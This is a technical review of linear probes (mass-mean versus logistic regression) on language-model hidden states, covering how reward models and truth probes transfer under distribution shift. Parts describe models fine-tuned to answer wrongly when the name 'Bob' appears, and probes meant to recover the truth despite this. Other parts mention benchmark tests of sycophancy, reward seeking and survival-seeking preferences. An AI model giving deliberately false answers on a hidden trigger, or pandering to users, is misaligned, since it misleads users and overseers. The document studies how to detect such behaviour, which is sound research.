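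All results below are for LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, compressed to four bits per weight. The researchers expect the compression to reduce accuracy by around 5%. They tuned on at most 650 examples and gave the methods no labels from the target data.

ChatGPT wrote 24 of the datasets entirely. Another 33 mix generated and existing text, and in most of these ChatGPT wrote only the worse responses. A probe fitted to such pairs could learn to recognize ChatGPT's style instead of failures to follow instructions.

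### Differential elicitation

The benchmark's score is called differential elicitation:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

$S$ is the accuracy on target pairs after tuning on source data. $Z$ is the accuracy of a zero-shot rule that picks the response with the higher average log-probability per token. $T$ represents what the model is capable of, and is the accuracy of the best available method after tuning on the target data or on a version of those data without spurious cues.

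Suppose the zero-shot rule is right on 54% of target pairs, a tuned reward model on 72%, and the best target-tuned model on 90%. Differential elicitation is then $(0.72 - 0.54)/0.90 = 0.20$, or 20%.

A high score does not always mean an accurate reward model. If the more probable response is nearly always the wrong one, $Z$ might be 0.05 and $T$ 0.95, and flipping a coin would score $(0.50 - 0.05)/0.95 = 0.47$. If $Z$ were 0.75, the same coin would score −0.26. It therefore helps to subtract the score for random guessing on the same shift:

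$$\mathrm{DE} - \mathrm{DE}_{\text{guess}} = \frac{S - 0.5}{T}$$

This difference is positive only if the reward model beats chance. Clymer and colleagues list a "Random" baseline for each shift but don't define it. Its average accuracy of 0.50 and almost perfect calibration fit coin-flipping better than they fit a randomly chosen direction.

### How Mass Mean Shift ranks two responses

An attention head is a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs a short vector. Mass Mean Shift uses these vectors, taken at the last token, instead of the hidden state after the whole layer. For each head, the researchers train a logistic classifier to separate good source examples from bad ones, then keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate on the source data. They use the classifiers only to select heads.

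For each of these heads, they subtract the mean output for bad responses from the mean output for good ones, which gives a mass-mean direction $\delta_k$ for head $k$. To compare responses A and B to the same instruction, they take the difference between the head's two outputs, $a_k^A - a_k^B$, and compute its cosine similarity with $\delta_k$. The final score is the average over heads:

$$\frac{1}{48}\sum_{k=1}^{48}\frac{\delta_k \cdot (a_k^A - a_k^B)}{\lVert \delta_k\rVert\,\lVert a_k^A - a_k^B\rVert}$$

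A ranks first if the average is positive.

With one head, this rule would rank pairs as a mass-mean probe does, because dividing by the vectors' lengths cannot change the sign of the score. With 48 heads, the rule is no longer a linear probe, because each head contributes a number between −1 and 1 however far apart the two responses are. As in voting, the combined result can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible for a single linear probe.

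Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), another method in the comparison, is closer to a mass-mean probe on hidden states. In GENIES it also uses a difference of means, but takes it from the hidden states of 16 selected layers. Clymer and colleagues ran LAT with two prompts, the one used for Mass Mean Shift and one that asked the model to consider how far the responder had followed the instruction.

Logistic regression thus helped choose the heads but never ranked a target response. The LoRA fine-tuning baseline cannot replace a logistic-regression probe in the comparison, because it also changes the internal states. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fits both kinds of probe to the same layer and training data, but its probes detect truth in medical question answering.

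### The published averages

The table gives the results for the two mass-mean methods and three baselines.

| Method | Differential elicitation | Accuracy without shift | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| LAT, same prompt | 9% | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| LAT, other prompt | 4% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Zero-shot rule | 0% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
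| Random | −1% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A method that matched the target-tuned accuracy on every shift would score 48%, and Mass Mean Shift scored a quarter of that. Changing the prompt lowered LAT's score by five points, more than half of the gap between Mass Mean Shift and LoRA.

LoRA scored higher when the tuning and test data came from the same distribution, at 0.94 against 0.86, so its low benchmark score reflects poor transfer rather than a failure to learn the task. But among the methods that read internal states, those that were more accurate without a shift also tended to transfer better. A logistic-regression probe often beats a mass-mean direction on familiar data. It would have beaten Mass Mean Shift on GENIES too if it followed the pattern of the internal-state methods, but lost if it behaved like LoRA, and the published results are not enough to tell which would have happened.

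To compute the calibration error, the researchers sort predictions into five bins by probability, compare each bin's average probability with its share of correct predictions, and take the root mean square of the gaps. They get probabilities for Mass Mean Shift by fitting a logistic function to its average cosine similarity on source data. Its error of 0.30 means a typical gap of 30 percentage points, which is better than LoRA's 0.37 but still far too large to rely on the probabilities. Random guessing has an error of only 0.01 because it assigns a probability of about one half and is right about half the time.

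Clymer and colleagues also give separate averages for extreme and probing shifts, which together seem to cover all 69. Mass Mean Shift and LoRA tie at 7% on the extreme shifts, but Mass Mean Shift leads by 14% to 9% on the probing shifts. So its advantage is mainly on data that the researchers designed to expose a particular mistake, not on changes of topic, difficulty or language in general.

### Where the lead comes from

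The results for individual shifts are below, ordered by Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA. Alpaca is a collection of general instructions and responses, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Source → target | Mass Mean Shift | LoRA | Lead | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, short → long | 0.63 | 0.00 | +0.63 | 0.52 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → sycophancy (mimicry) | 0.23 | −0.10 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
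| Alpaca, low → high quality | 0.22 | 0.09 | +0.13 | 0.38 |
| Raven matrices → US history | 0.17 | 0.05 | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → Raven matrices | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 | −0.28 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → Spanish output | 0.16 | 0.15 | +0.01 | −0.21 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → wrong answers (ARC) | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0.36 |
| US history, textbook → fiction | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → reward seeking | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
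| Alpaca, easy → hard | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Code, easy → hard | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → ranking logic | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Math → Change My View | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → TruthfulQA | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| Alpaca and MMLU → survival and influence | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

Mass Mean Shift scores higher than LoRA on 7 of the 15 shifts and lower on 8. Its leads in the table add up to 0.98, and the top two rows account for 0.96 of that. On the other 13 shifts, Mass Mean Shift averages 10.2% and LoRA 10.0%. LAT with the same prompt depends even more on the top two rows, where it scores 0.53 and 0.41. It averages 4.4% on the other 13, well behind LoRA.

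Averaging the rows gives 14.5% for Mass Mean Shift and 8.0% for LoRA, but the published averages are 12% and 4%. The row averages for the other listed methods are also higher than published, by differing amounts, so a single offset doesn't explain the discrepancy. Mass Mean Shift still ranks first, but its lead over LoRA shrinks from 8 points to 6.5, with a standard error of about 5 points across the 15 shifts.

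#### The two decisive shifts

In the top row, the preferred response is always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data, so a reward model that learned to prefer short responses would be wrong on every target pair. LoRA and the zero-shot rule both score 0.00. Coin-flipping scores 0.52, so both must have been right on only a few percent of the pairs. Mass Mean Shift was right on about 60%, so its large lead comes from avoiding an almost complete reversal of the preferences rather than from ranking the long responses well.

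When Clymer and colleagues drew 10% of the LoRA tuning examples from the long-response target data, the model still preferred short responses.

The second row shows results for a test of whether the reward model prefers responses that pander to the user. Clymer and colleagues report the zero-shot and target-tuned accuracies for this target elsewhere, so the scores can be converted to accuracies of about 74% for Mass Mean Shift and 42% for LoRA. But LoRA's failure depended on the source data. After tuning on Raven matrices, which are visual pattern puzzles turned into text, LoRA picked the right response on the same target 94% of the time. Mixing about six target examples into the 650 Alpaca and MMLU examples also greatly raised its accuracy. Mass Mean Shift's advantage on this shift matters most when developers have no labels for the target task and no better source data.

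#### Easy to hard

Two of the 15 shifts go from easy to hard problems, and Mass Mean Shift scores slightly below LoRA on both, by 0.02 and 0.03. On Alpaca, both methods rank about four in five hard pairs correctly. On code, both have negative scores, so the untuned zero-shot rule would have done better than either. LAT with the same prompt scores even lower on code, at −0.24. The differences between Mass Mean Shift and LoRA are too small to favor fine-tuning, but they don't support the idea that mass-mean directions transfer better to harder problems. Direct comparisons with logistic regression on difficulty shifts are more informative.

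The quality shift from Alpaca is a similar test, since it goes from poor responses to good ones that are harder to tell apart. Mass Mean Shift beats LoRA by 0.13, but both do worse than random guessing. The scores imply that Mass Mean Shift picked the better response on roughly a third of the pairs and LoRA on fewer than a quarter.

#### Results near or below chance

Clymer and colleagues report that Mass Mean Shift is close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. They do not name the six, but based on the gaps to the random baseline, these appear to be the quality shift, wrong answers, reward seeking, TruthfulQA, survival and influence, and Change My View. Change My View is a weak test because the task is to pick which online comment got more upvotes, and a human checker agreed with the labels on only 14 of 23 examples.

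The clearest failure was on the wrong-answers dataset, where the instructions ask for an incorrect answer to a science question, so a reward model should prefer the incorrect response. Mass Mean Shift did so on only about 11% of pairs, and LoRA on about 10%. Both had learned something close to correctness or helpfulness from the source data, where these qualities coincide with following instructions. On the reward-seeking dataset, where the prompt offers a reward for disobeying, both had about 50% accuracy.

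On the benchmark's six probing shifts, Mass Mean Shift averages 19% and LoRA 6%. Random guessing gets 19.5%, so Mass Mean Shift's mean accuracy on these shifts is about 50%. On the nine extreme shifts, both methods are well above chance on average, with Mass Mean Shift at 12%, LoRA at 9% and guessing at −10%. Mass Mean Shift had fewer reversed rankings than LoRA. It was clearly below chance on two shifts, compared with four for LoRA.

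### Class means as a ranking rule for reasoning

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later method, also ranks answers using class means, but is not quite a mass-mean probe. It subtracts a model's hidden states at the start of its reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. It averages these changes separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to math problems. To choose among 64 new solutions to a problem, it ranks them by how close their changes are to the average for correct solutions.

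For a single layer, this idea is close to a mass-mean probe. If $x$ is the change in hidden state, then

$$\lVert x - \mu_-\rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_+\rVert^2 = 2\,\delta \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

Comparing the squared distances to the two means therefore gives the same order as projecting onto the mass-mean direction. But CLUE averages unsquared distances over all layers and ranks solutions only by their distance to the mean of correct solutions. A solution that differs from that mean in an irrelevant way, such as by having an unusual topic, ranks lower even if its projection onto $\delta$ is high.

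Liang and colleagues tested the ranking on two new math contests and on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions outside mathematics. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On the contests, the top-ranked solution was correct about 7 percentage points more often than an average one. On GPQA the gain fell to about 1 point, and for Polaris-4B the top-ranked solution was correct less often than an average one (52.5% against 55.2%). The top-ranked solution was also less accurate than a majority vote over all 64 solutions for two of the three models.

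The ranking was more useful as a filter before a majority vote. On GPQA, Polaris-4B reached 59.6% with a vote over the 16 top-ranked solutions, compared with 56.6% with a vote over all 64. Of the other two models, one gained 1.5 points and the other gained nothing. The experiment had no logistic-regression baseline, so it shows how much of the mass-mean direction's signal remained when the subject changed, but not whether another direction would have kept more.

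### Logistic reward heads on frozen states

The most detailed recent test of a linear reward model on frozen hidden states uses images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) make worse copies of captions from the web, for instance by changing a red fence to a blue one. They use Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, and average its hidden states over the caption's tokens. They then train one linear head to score the original above the copy, using the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the head a form of logistic regression. They test it on benchmarks where people or AI judges have compared responses from various models.

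This is a large shift in both content and kind of response, and the head often transfers well, though unevenly. On VL-RewardBench, which was not used in the design, the head for the 32-billion-parameter model is right on 72.4% of pairs, compared with a published result of 65.8% for GPT-4o as a judge. But on a general-preference subset, the head gets only 47.5%.

Li and colleagues also compared a linear head on the frozen network with full fine-tuning. They trained both on the same 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset, using the 2-billion-parameter model. After they removed test items that overlapped with RLAIF-V, the linear head was right on 67.2% of VL-RewardBench and the fine-tuned model on 72.7%. This reverses the GENIES average, where the method on frozen states beat fine-tuning. However, a linear head trained on 15,000 pairs of original and altered captions, again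 with the network frozen, reached 74.7%, so the choice of source pairs mattered more here than whether the network was frozen. Each result comes from a single training run.

The study did not test a plain mass-mean direction. The optimal head is a weighted average of the differences between better and worse captions, with more weight on the pairs it still gets wrong. Equal weights would give the mass-mean direction.

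Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, penalty and a factor that scales the scores. All of them ranked at least 99.5% of source pairs correctly, and choosing among them changed accuracy on the target benchmark by only 0.0003. Because a stronger penalty or a smaller scaling factor moves the optimal head closer to the mass-mean direction, this small change may mean that the exact weighting of pairs matters little in this setting. This is only weak evidence, because the heads were trained briefly with the AdamW optimizer and may not have reached that optimum.

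#### Length again

In one case from the same study, logistic training left a nuisance feature, response length, uncontrolled. The correlation between score and response length was −0.57 for the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 for the 8-billion one, even though two thirds of the altered captions have exactly the same length as the originals and the rest are shorter. On a safety and bias subset where length happens to predict the label, the 2-billion model's head scored 99.8% and the 8-billion model's head scored 18.7%.

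This happens because training compares each original caption with all eight altered captions in a batch, including those for other images, and caption lengths differ widely between images. Logistic regression gives more weight to the comparisons it gets wrong, so these length differences may not cancel out. If all pairs matched exactly in length and the hidden states encoded length along one direction, the average difference along that direction would be zero, so a mass-mean direction would have no length component. Its scores could still correlate with length through other features.

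Li and colleagues also trained a head to prefer human captions to the model's own. The head chose correctly on 36% of benchmark pairs, well below chance. They conclude that it learned to distinguish human from machine writing, which doesn't help when both responses come from models. The GENIES datasets with ChatGPT-written bad responses carry a similar risk.

#### From ranking pairs to choosing the best response

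People often use a reward model to pick one response from many, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Li and colleagues found that a head's benchmark accuracy on pairs did not predict how much it improved the chosen response in their best-of-16 tests. Two heads trained on different parts of the altered captions had nearly equal accuracy on one benchmark, 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed by 6.4 points in detecting hallucinations on another.

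Training the head on the model's own mistakes helped. The researchers had the model write captions and answers, labeled them with automatic checks, and retrained the head to separate the successes from the failures. Choosing captions with this head reduced hallucinations by 5.1 percentage points compared with the model's default output, and by 4.1 points on captioning prompts held out of training. But the head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%, below that of the heads it replaced.

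### How close the two directions are on small samples

Other work shows that simple linear methods can find a signal about answer quality, but does not test that signal under distribution shift. In a preliminary experiment, *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reduces the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to 50 dimensions and applies LDA, the covariance-corrected version of the mass-mean direction. LDA classifies solutions to math problems as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy at every layer.

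A probe can score high because its test is faulty. Kirin first reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe of human preferences, but the test examples came from the same pairs as the training examples. Splitting the data by pair, among other corrections, lowered the accuracy to 61.5%. The choice of layer can also leak information about the target. Li and colleagues chose their layer using one labeled benchmark, so they do not count that benchmark as evidence of transfer. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) is stricter and chooses each probe's layer using only unshifted problems.

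*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It computes a mean direction from 50 labeled examples and uses it to choose among candidate answers. The result is within 2.1 percentage points of that of a logistic regression trained on 50 examples. Such a small gap is plausible when there are far more dimensions than examples. It does not by itself show which direction would rank answers better after a shift, or with hundreds of examples, as in GENIES.

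## Which direction transfers better from easy questions to hard ones?

Mallen and colleagues made the main direct comparison on difficulty, fitting mass-mean, logistic-regression and LDA probes to the same models. When the questions became harder but the model still answered truthfully, mass-mean directions transferred best. When the model also switched to giving false answers, mass-mean and logistic regression had nearly equal average AUROCs, 0.69 and 0.68. Logistic regression did better, 0.75 to 0.72, when the probes used hidden states from two opposite answers to each question.

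These experiments date from 2023, with a revision in 2024, and the models are weak by 2026 standards. Few later studies fit both kinds of probe and test them on harder questions.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen and colleagues tested whether a probe can recover the correct answer from a model's activations when the model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They know the correct answer in both cases, so they can grade the probe even when the model's answer is wrong.

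The experiment uses 12 datasets. Five are arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The other seven cover capitals, hemispheres, populations, authors, science questions (SciQ), sentiment, and natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset has its own measure of difficulty, and the probes are trained on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on the hardest quarter.

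The rule for choosing the layer uses only data like the training data, so hard questions play no part in it.

In Alice's contexts, the true answer is the same as the answer the model has learned to give, so the labels for a probe fitted only there match both equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that a probe fitted only where a model complies cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, and can fail even though the truth is still linearly recoverable. If the prescribed answer in a new context is always the opposite of the truth, a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 for one has an AUROC of 0.2 for the other. With both averaging and logistic regression, which of the two the probe tracks depends on how the model encodes them and how the method weights the examples.

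### What greater difficulty can change

Harder questions may simply weaken the signal. Suppose they shrink the gap between the class means from $\delta$ to $c\,\delta$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, and leave the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ unchanged. For any direction $w$, the signal-to-noise ratio is then

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{hard}}(w) = \frac{c\; w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}} = c\;\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{easy}}(w)$$

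The gap shrinks by the same fraction for every probe, so the direction that ranks easy answers best also ranks hard answers best. In the earlier two-number example, halving the gap lowers the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.62 for the mass-mean direction and from 0.85 to 0.70 for the covariance-corrected direction.

A mass-mean direction can overtake a probe that beat it on easy questions only if something else changes, such as the direction of the difference between the class means or the way the nuisance features vary. Suppose that in the same example both numbers keep their variance of 5 but no longer rise and fall together. The corrected direction still subtracts part of the second number, which now only adds noise. With the full gap between the means, the corrected direction has an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.74 for mass-mean.

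Logistic regression also depends heavily on the easy questions that are hardest to classify. The extra weight on these borderline examples would help if they resemble the hard questions, but would hurt if they are oddities, such as wrongly labeled or strangely worded items. Finding out which is the case requires experiments.

### Harder questions, truthful answers

The cleanest test of difficulty keeps Alice in the prompt throughout, so the model answers truthfully on both easy and hard questions and only the difficulty changes. Mallen and colleagues found that mass-mean probes generalized better in this test than the other linear classifiers. They plot the result but don't tabulate the values.

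This is the best direct evidence in favor of mass-mean directions on harder problems. It is stronger than the near-ties on the two easy-to-hard shifts in GENIES, which did not include a logistic-regression probe. But it concerns the correctness of short answers to questions with definite solutions. Scoring essays or research plans with a reward model would be difficult in a different way.

### Harder questions, untruthful answers

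In the most difficult test, the probes are trained on easy questions with Alice and then rank answers to hard questions with Bob. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the probe uses | Mass-mean | Logistic regression | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state per question | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Contrast pairs | 0.72 | 0.75 | not compared here |

With one hidden state per question, mass-mean beats logistic regression by an average of 0.01 across 12 datasets. That is a total of about 0.12, plus or minus 0.12 for rounding, so a single dataset could account for the whole lead. LDA trails by much more, possibly because it corrects for the variation among easy questions, which may not match the variation among hard ones.

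Mass-mean's advantage in truthful contexts nearly disappears when the persona changes along with the difficulty. A direction that holds up on larger numbers or more obscure facts can still work less well on a model that has learned to give wrong answers.

The ranking of the probing methods also depends on how the model is fine-tuned to be untruthful. The main results are for models fine-tuned with LoRA, and the ranking changed when Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead. This is another reason not to read much into a lead of 0.01.

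#### Performance gap recovered

An AUROC of 0.69 can be a good or a poor result, depending on how many of the hard questions the model can answer at all. If it has no idea what the product of two large numbers is, no direction in its hidden states will reveal the answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore also report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC of the probe} - \text{AUROC of the untruthful output}}{\text{AUROC of the truthful output} - \text{AUROC of the untruthful output}}$$

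All three values measure agreement with the truth. The denominator is how much worse the model's own answers get when Bob replaces Alice. If the answers have an AUROC of 0.9 with Alice and 0.4 with Bob, a probe that reaches 0.8 with Bob recovers 0.4 of the 0.5 gap, or 80%. A PGR of 0 means that the probe is no better than the untruthful output, and a PGR above 100% means that it is better than the truthful output.

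On any one dataset, PGR ranks the probes in the same order as AUROC, because the other two values in PGR are the same for every probe. Rankings by average across datasets can differ, because the same gain in AUROC raises PGR more where the gap is small.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when only the persona changed and 75% of it when the questions also became harder. So a linear probe could still access most of the model's knowledge in both cases.

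### Why contrast pairs help

A contrast pair consists of two prompts that are identical except for the answer at the end, such as "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No". The probe uses the hidden states from both prompts and can compare them.

A simple model shows what the comparison removes. Let $z_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is true and −1 if it is false. Split the two hidden states into a part $q_i$ that comes from the question, a part $a$ that comes from the word "Yes" or "No", a part $v$ that encodes whether the completed answer is correct, and noise:

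$$\phi_i^{+} = q_i + \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 z_i v + e_i^{+}, \qquad \phi_i^{-} = q_i - \tfrac12 a - \tfrac12 z_i v + e_i^{-}$$

Subtracting gives

$$\phi_i^{+} - \phi_i^{-} = a + z_i v + (e_i^{+} - e_i^{-})$$

As with preference pairs, the question's own part, $q_i$, cancels. The part $a$ is the same for every claim, so it shifts all scores equally without changing the ranking. Even if $q_i$ were zero, the signal-to-noise ratio would rise by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because the probe has two readings with independent noise. However, subtraction cannot restore a signal that is weak because the model is unsure about hard questions, since $v$ itself is smaller for them.

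Both methods did better with contrast pairs, but logistic regression gained more than mass-mean (0.07 versus 0.03). One possible reason is that with pairs, logistic regression no longer has to correct for differences between questions. Mallen and colleagues' averages fit this explanation but don't test it.

The results on contrast pairs are arguably more relevant to reward models, which are also used to compare two responses to the same prompt. On these pairs, the most demanding test slightly favors logistic regression, even though mass-mean does as well or better on single states. But the responses in a contrast pair differ only by one short answer, while two essays also differ in length, style and many other ways.

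### Arithmetic and everything else

Mass-mean and logistic regression nearly tie overall on single hidden states, but mass-mean leads on all five arithmetic datasets, while logistic regression leads on hemispheres, SciQ, sentiment and NLI.

The five arithmetic datasets share a format and similar errors, so the mass-mean direction's five wins on them are weaker evidence than five wins on unrelated tasks would be. With two arithmetic datasets instead of five, logistic regression would probably have had the higher overall average. The results give some reason to prefer the mass-mean direction for ranking answers to calculations, but not for science questions or judgments about text.

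The kind of difficulty may explain part of the split. Harder addition questions have larger numbers but otherwise look the same, so a direction averaged over the small sums might carry over well. Hard science questions can differ from easy ones in vocabulary, subject and the reasoning they need, so the topic can shift along with the difficulty even within one dataset. One could test this hypothesis by matching easy and hard questions on topic before fitting the probes.

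### Adding more structure to the mass-mean direction

A later experiment on the same 12 tasks asked whether a more elaborate method could improve on a mass-mean direction. A team from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and elsewhere developed a method called VINC-S. It scores a unit-length direction $w$ by a weighted sum of four terms and picks the direction with the highest total. The terms reward directions that

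- spread different statements widely
- give paraphrases of a statement similar scores
- give the two halves of a contrast pair opposite scores
- separate the labeled true examples from the false ones.

Used alone, the last term yields the mass-mean direction. The covariance matrix of just two points, the class means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, is proportional to $\delta\delta^{\top}$, so the term is proportional to

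$$w^{\top}\delta\,\delta^{\top}w = (w \cdot \delta)^2$$

Among unit vectors, this quantity is largest when $w$ points along $\delta$. The mass-mean probe is therefore a special case of VINC-S, so the team could compare the two to see what the other terms add.

They added very little. On the test from easy questions with Alice to hard questions with Bob, the mass-mean direction had an AUROC of 0.63, averaged over all layers, and the best settings reached 0.648. A direction that used labels only to decide which end meant "true" reached 0.611. These values aren't comparable with the 0.69 and 0.72 above, because they are for one of two ways of writing the paraphrases and the average includes layers that a researcher would normally reject. At the layer chosen by Mallen and colleagues' rule, nearly every setting that rewarded spread did about equally well.

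The team did not include a logistic-regression probe in this comparison, but its results suggest that, on these tasks, quite different methods of finding a direction transfer similarly. How the direction was used seemed to matter more. Averaging scores over paraphrases and subtracting them within contrast pairs had a large effect, and the team reports that at least the subtraction was often necessary for good performance.

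It also points out a flaw in the setup that may make contrast pairs perform worse. Fine-tuning taught the models to behave differently for Alice and Bob at the last token of the prompt, but the hidden states for contrast pairs come from the answer token after it, a position the fine-tuning data didn't include.

### Easy-to-hard studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use newer models and harder target tasks, but they mostly leave the choice between the two directions open.

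Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of easy-to-hard transfer in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They fitted a probe on contrast pairs from statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material, including worked solutions to school math problems, political claims and online comments. They fitted the probe by minimizing cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss, and did not include a mass-mean probe.

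The researchers deliberately included distracting features in the target data. In one test, each math problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and one of the two, chosen at random, had a conspicuous but irrelevant feature. The prompt might mention a character who agreed with that solution, or the solution might have extra punctuation or an unusual tense. The probe had to pick the correct solution regardless. In another test, political statements differed in both accuracy and leaning.

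No method did reliably well, whether it used easy labels or none. Performance fell most when the irrelevant feature was the most salient to the model, and most methods picked up political leaning more readily than accuracy. Adding more simple datasets to the number comparisons made little difference in preliminary experiments. Canavan and colleagues used the layer that worked best for an unsupervised method, which may have put the easy-to-hard probe at a disadvantage.

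A mass-mean direction would have had no obvious protection against these features. The number comparisons contain no character who agrees with an answer, so neither method had examples of that feature to correct for. The mass-mean direction and the direction from L2-penalized logistic regression are both weighted sums of the source hidden states, so neither probe responds to a new feature whose direction is orthogonal to all those states. If the feature's direction overlaps with them, either probe may respond, and only experiments can show which responds more.

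*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also uses logistic-regression probes. It varies the instruction around each statement, for example by asking whether the statement is correct, whether it is true or false, or whether the model can evaluate it. The choice of instruction strongly affects how well the probes generalize, so a comparison of two directions under one wording might not hold under another.

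These probes had no intercept and were trained for 1,000 steps with the Adam optimizer. If the weights start at zero, Adam's first step changes almost every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient, whereas the first step of ordinary gradient descent on balanced data is in the mass-mean direction. Two logistic-regression probes can therefore differ noticeably after a short training run, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

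*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes were trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%, with results averaged over three random splits. One would normally expect labels from the target task to give the better probe. Simple statements may isolate the difference between true and false better than exam questions, which also differ in many other ways. If so, a developer could gain more from better easy examples than from a different formula for the direction.

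*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* fits both probes at the same layer, but its shifts are in style, specialty and source, not difficulty. It compares the two probes to test whether the L2 penalty helps logistic regression, but this comparison cannot isolate the penalty because a very heavy penalty turns logistic regression into a mass-mean probe. A better test would fit logistic regression on easy questions at several penalty strengths, include the mass-mean direction as the heavy-penalty limit, and evaluate them all on the same hard questions.

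## Which direction transfers better to new topics and new wordings?

Neither direction transfers consistently better. Six studies fitted both kinds of probe to the same model's internal states and tested them on new topics or wordings. Mass-mean did better in two, logistic regression did better in two, and the other two found little difference overall. The average gaps are mostly a few percentage points, while changing the training data or layer can shift accuracy by 10 points or more. All six studies concern truth, correctness or lying, not preferences between responses.

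### From cities and numbers to other statements

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to one narrow kind of statement, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They then measured accuracy on other true and false statements, including Spanish translations, facts about companies, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They compared mass-mean probes, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get very different scores.

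In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest of three models, mass-mean transferred worse than the other two methods. In the 13B and 70B models, the three methods performed about equally well. In these larger models, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary with every method.

Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest a reason for the difference between models. In the 7B model, the hidden states for number comparisons cluster by surface features, such as whether the statement contains the word "eighty". Logistic regression can correct for such features, but a mass-mean direction does not. In the larger models, much of the visible variation is between true and false statements, so there is less for logistic regression to correct.

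#### Why opposites help

Adding opposite statements to the training data improved average transfer. Marks and Tegmark combined the city statements with their negations, and "larger than" statements about numbers with "smaller than" ones. For cities, most of the gain was on other negated statements. For numbers, accuracy also rose on datasets very different from number comparisons.

They explain this with a feature that goes along with truth in one dataset and against it in the other. "Close association" is an example, since Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". Let $t$ be the part of the mean difference that both datasets share and $f$ the part that reverses:

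$$\delta_{\text{plain}} = t + f, \qquad \delta_{\text{negated}} = t - f$$

With equal numbers of true and false statements in two datasets of equal size, the mass-mean direction for the combined data is the average of the two:

$$\delta_{\text{both}} = \tfrac12(\delta_{\text{plain}} + \delta_{\text{negated}}) = t$$

The reversing feature $f$ cancels out of the mass-mean direction. Logistic regression also loses the link between $f$ and the label, and its direction can tilt away from $f$ if $f$ overlaps with $t$.

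If the training data contain only plain statements, the gap between the average scores of true and false negated statements is

$$\delta_{\text{plain}} \cdot \delta_{\text{negated}} = \lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert f\rVert^2$$

The probe therefore tends to rank negated statements backwards when $f$ is longer than $t$. If $f$ and $t$ are equally long, the two mean differences are orthogonal and the average gap is zero. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in the 13B model. In early layers, plain and negated city statements separate in opposite directions. These directions become roughly orthogonal further on and align in later layers.

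Training a probe on both statements and their opposites doesn't always help. For the 70B model, the mass-mean probe trained on statements about cities and their negations did poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

#### Probable text is a poor substitute for truth

As a control, they fitted probes to nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Some of these probes were accurate on Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones, so probability is not a reliable cue to truth. The probes fitted to factual statements must therefore use more than probability.

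Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran the reverse check for grammaticality. They fitted mass-mean probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary sentences, but across 25 models, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

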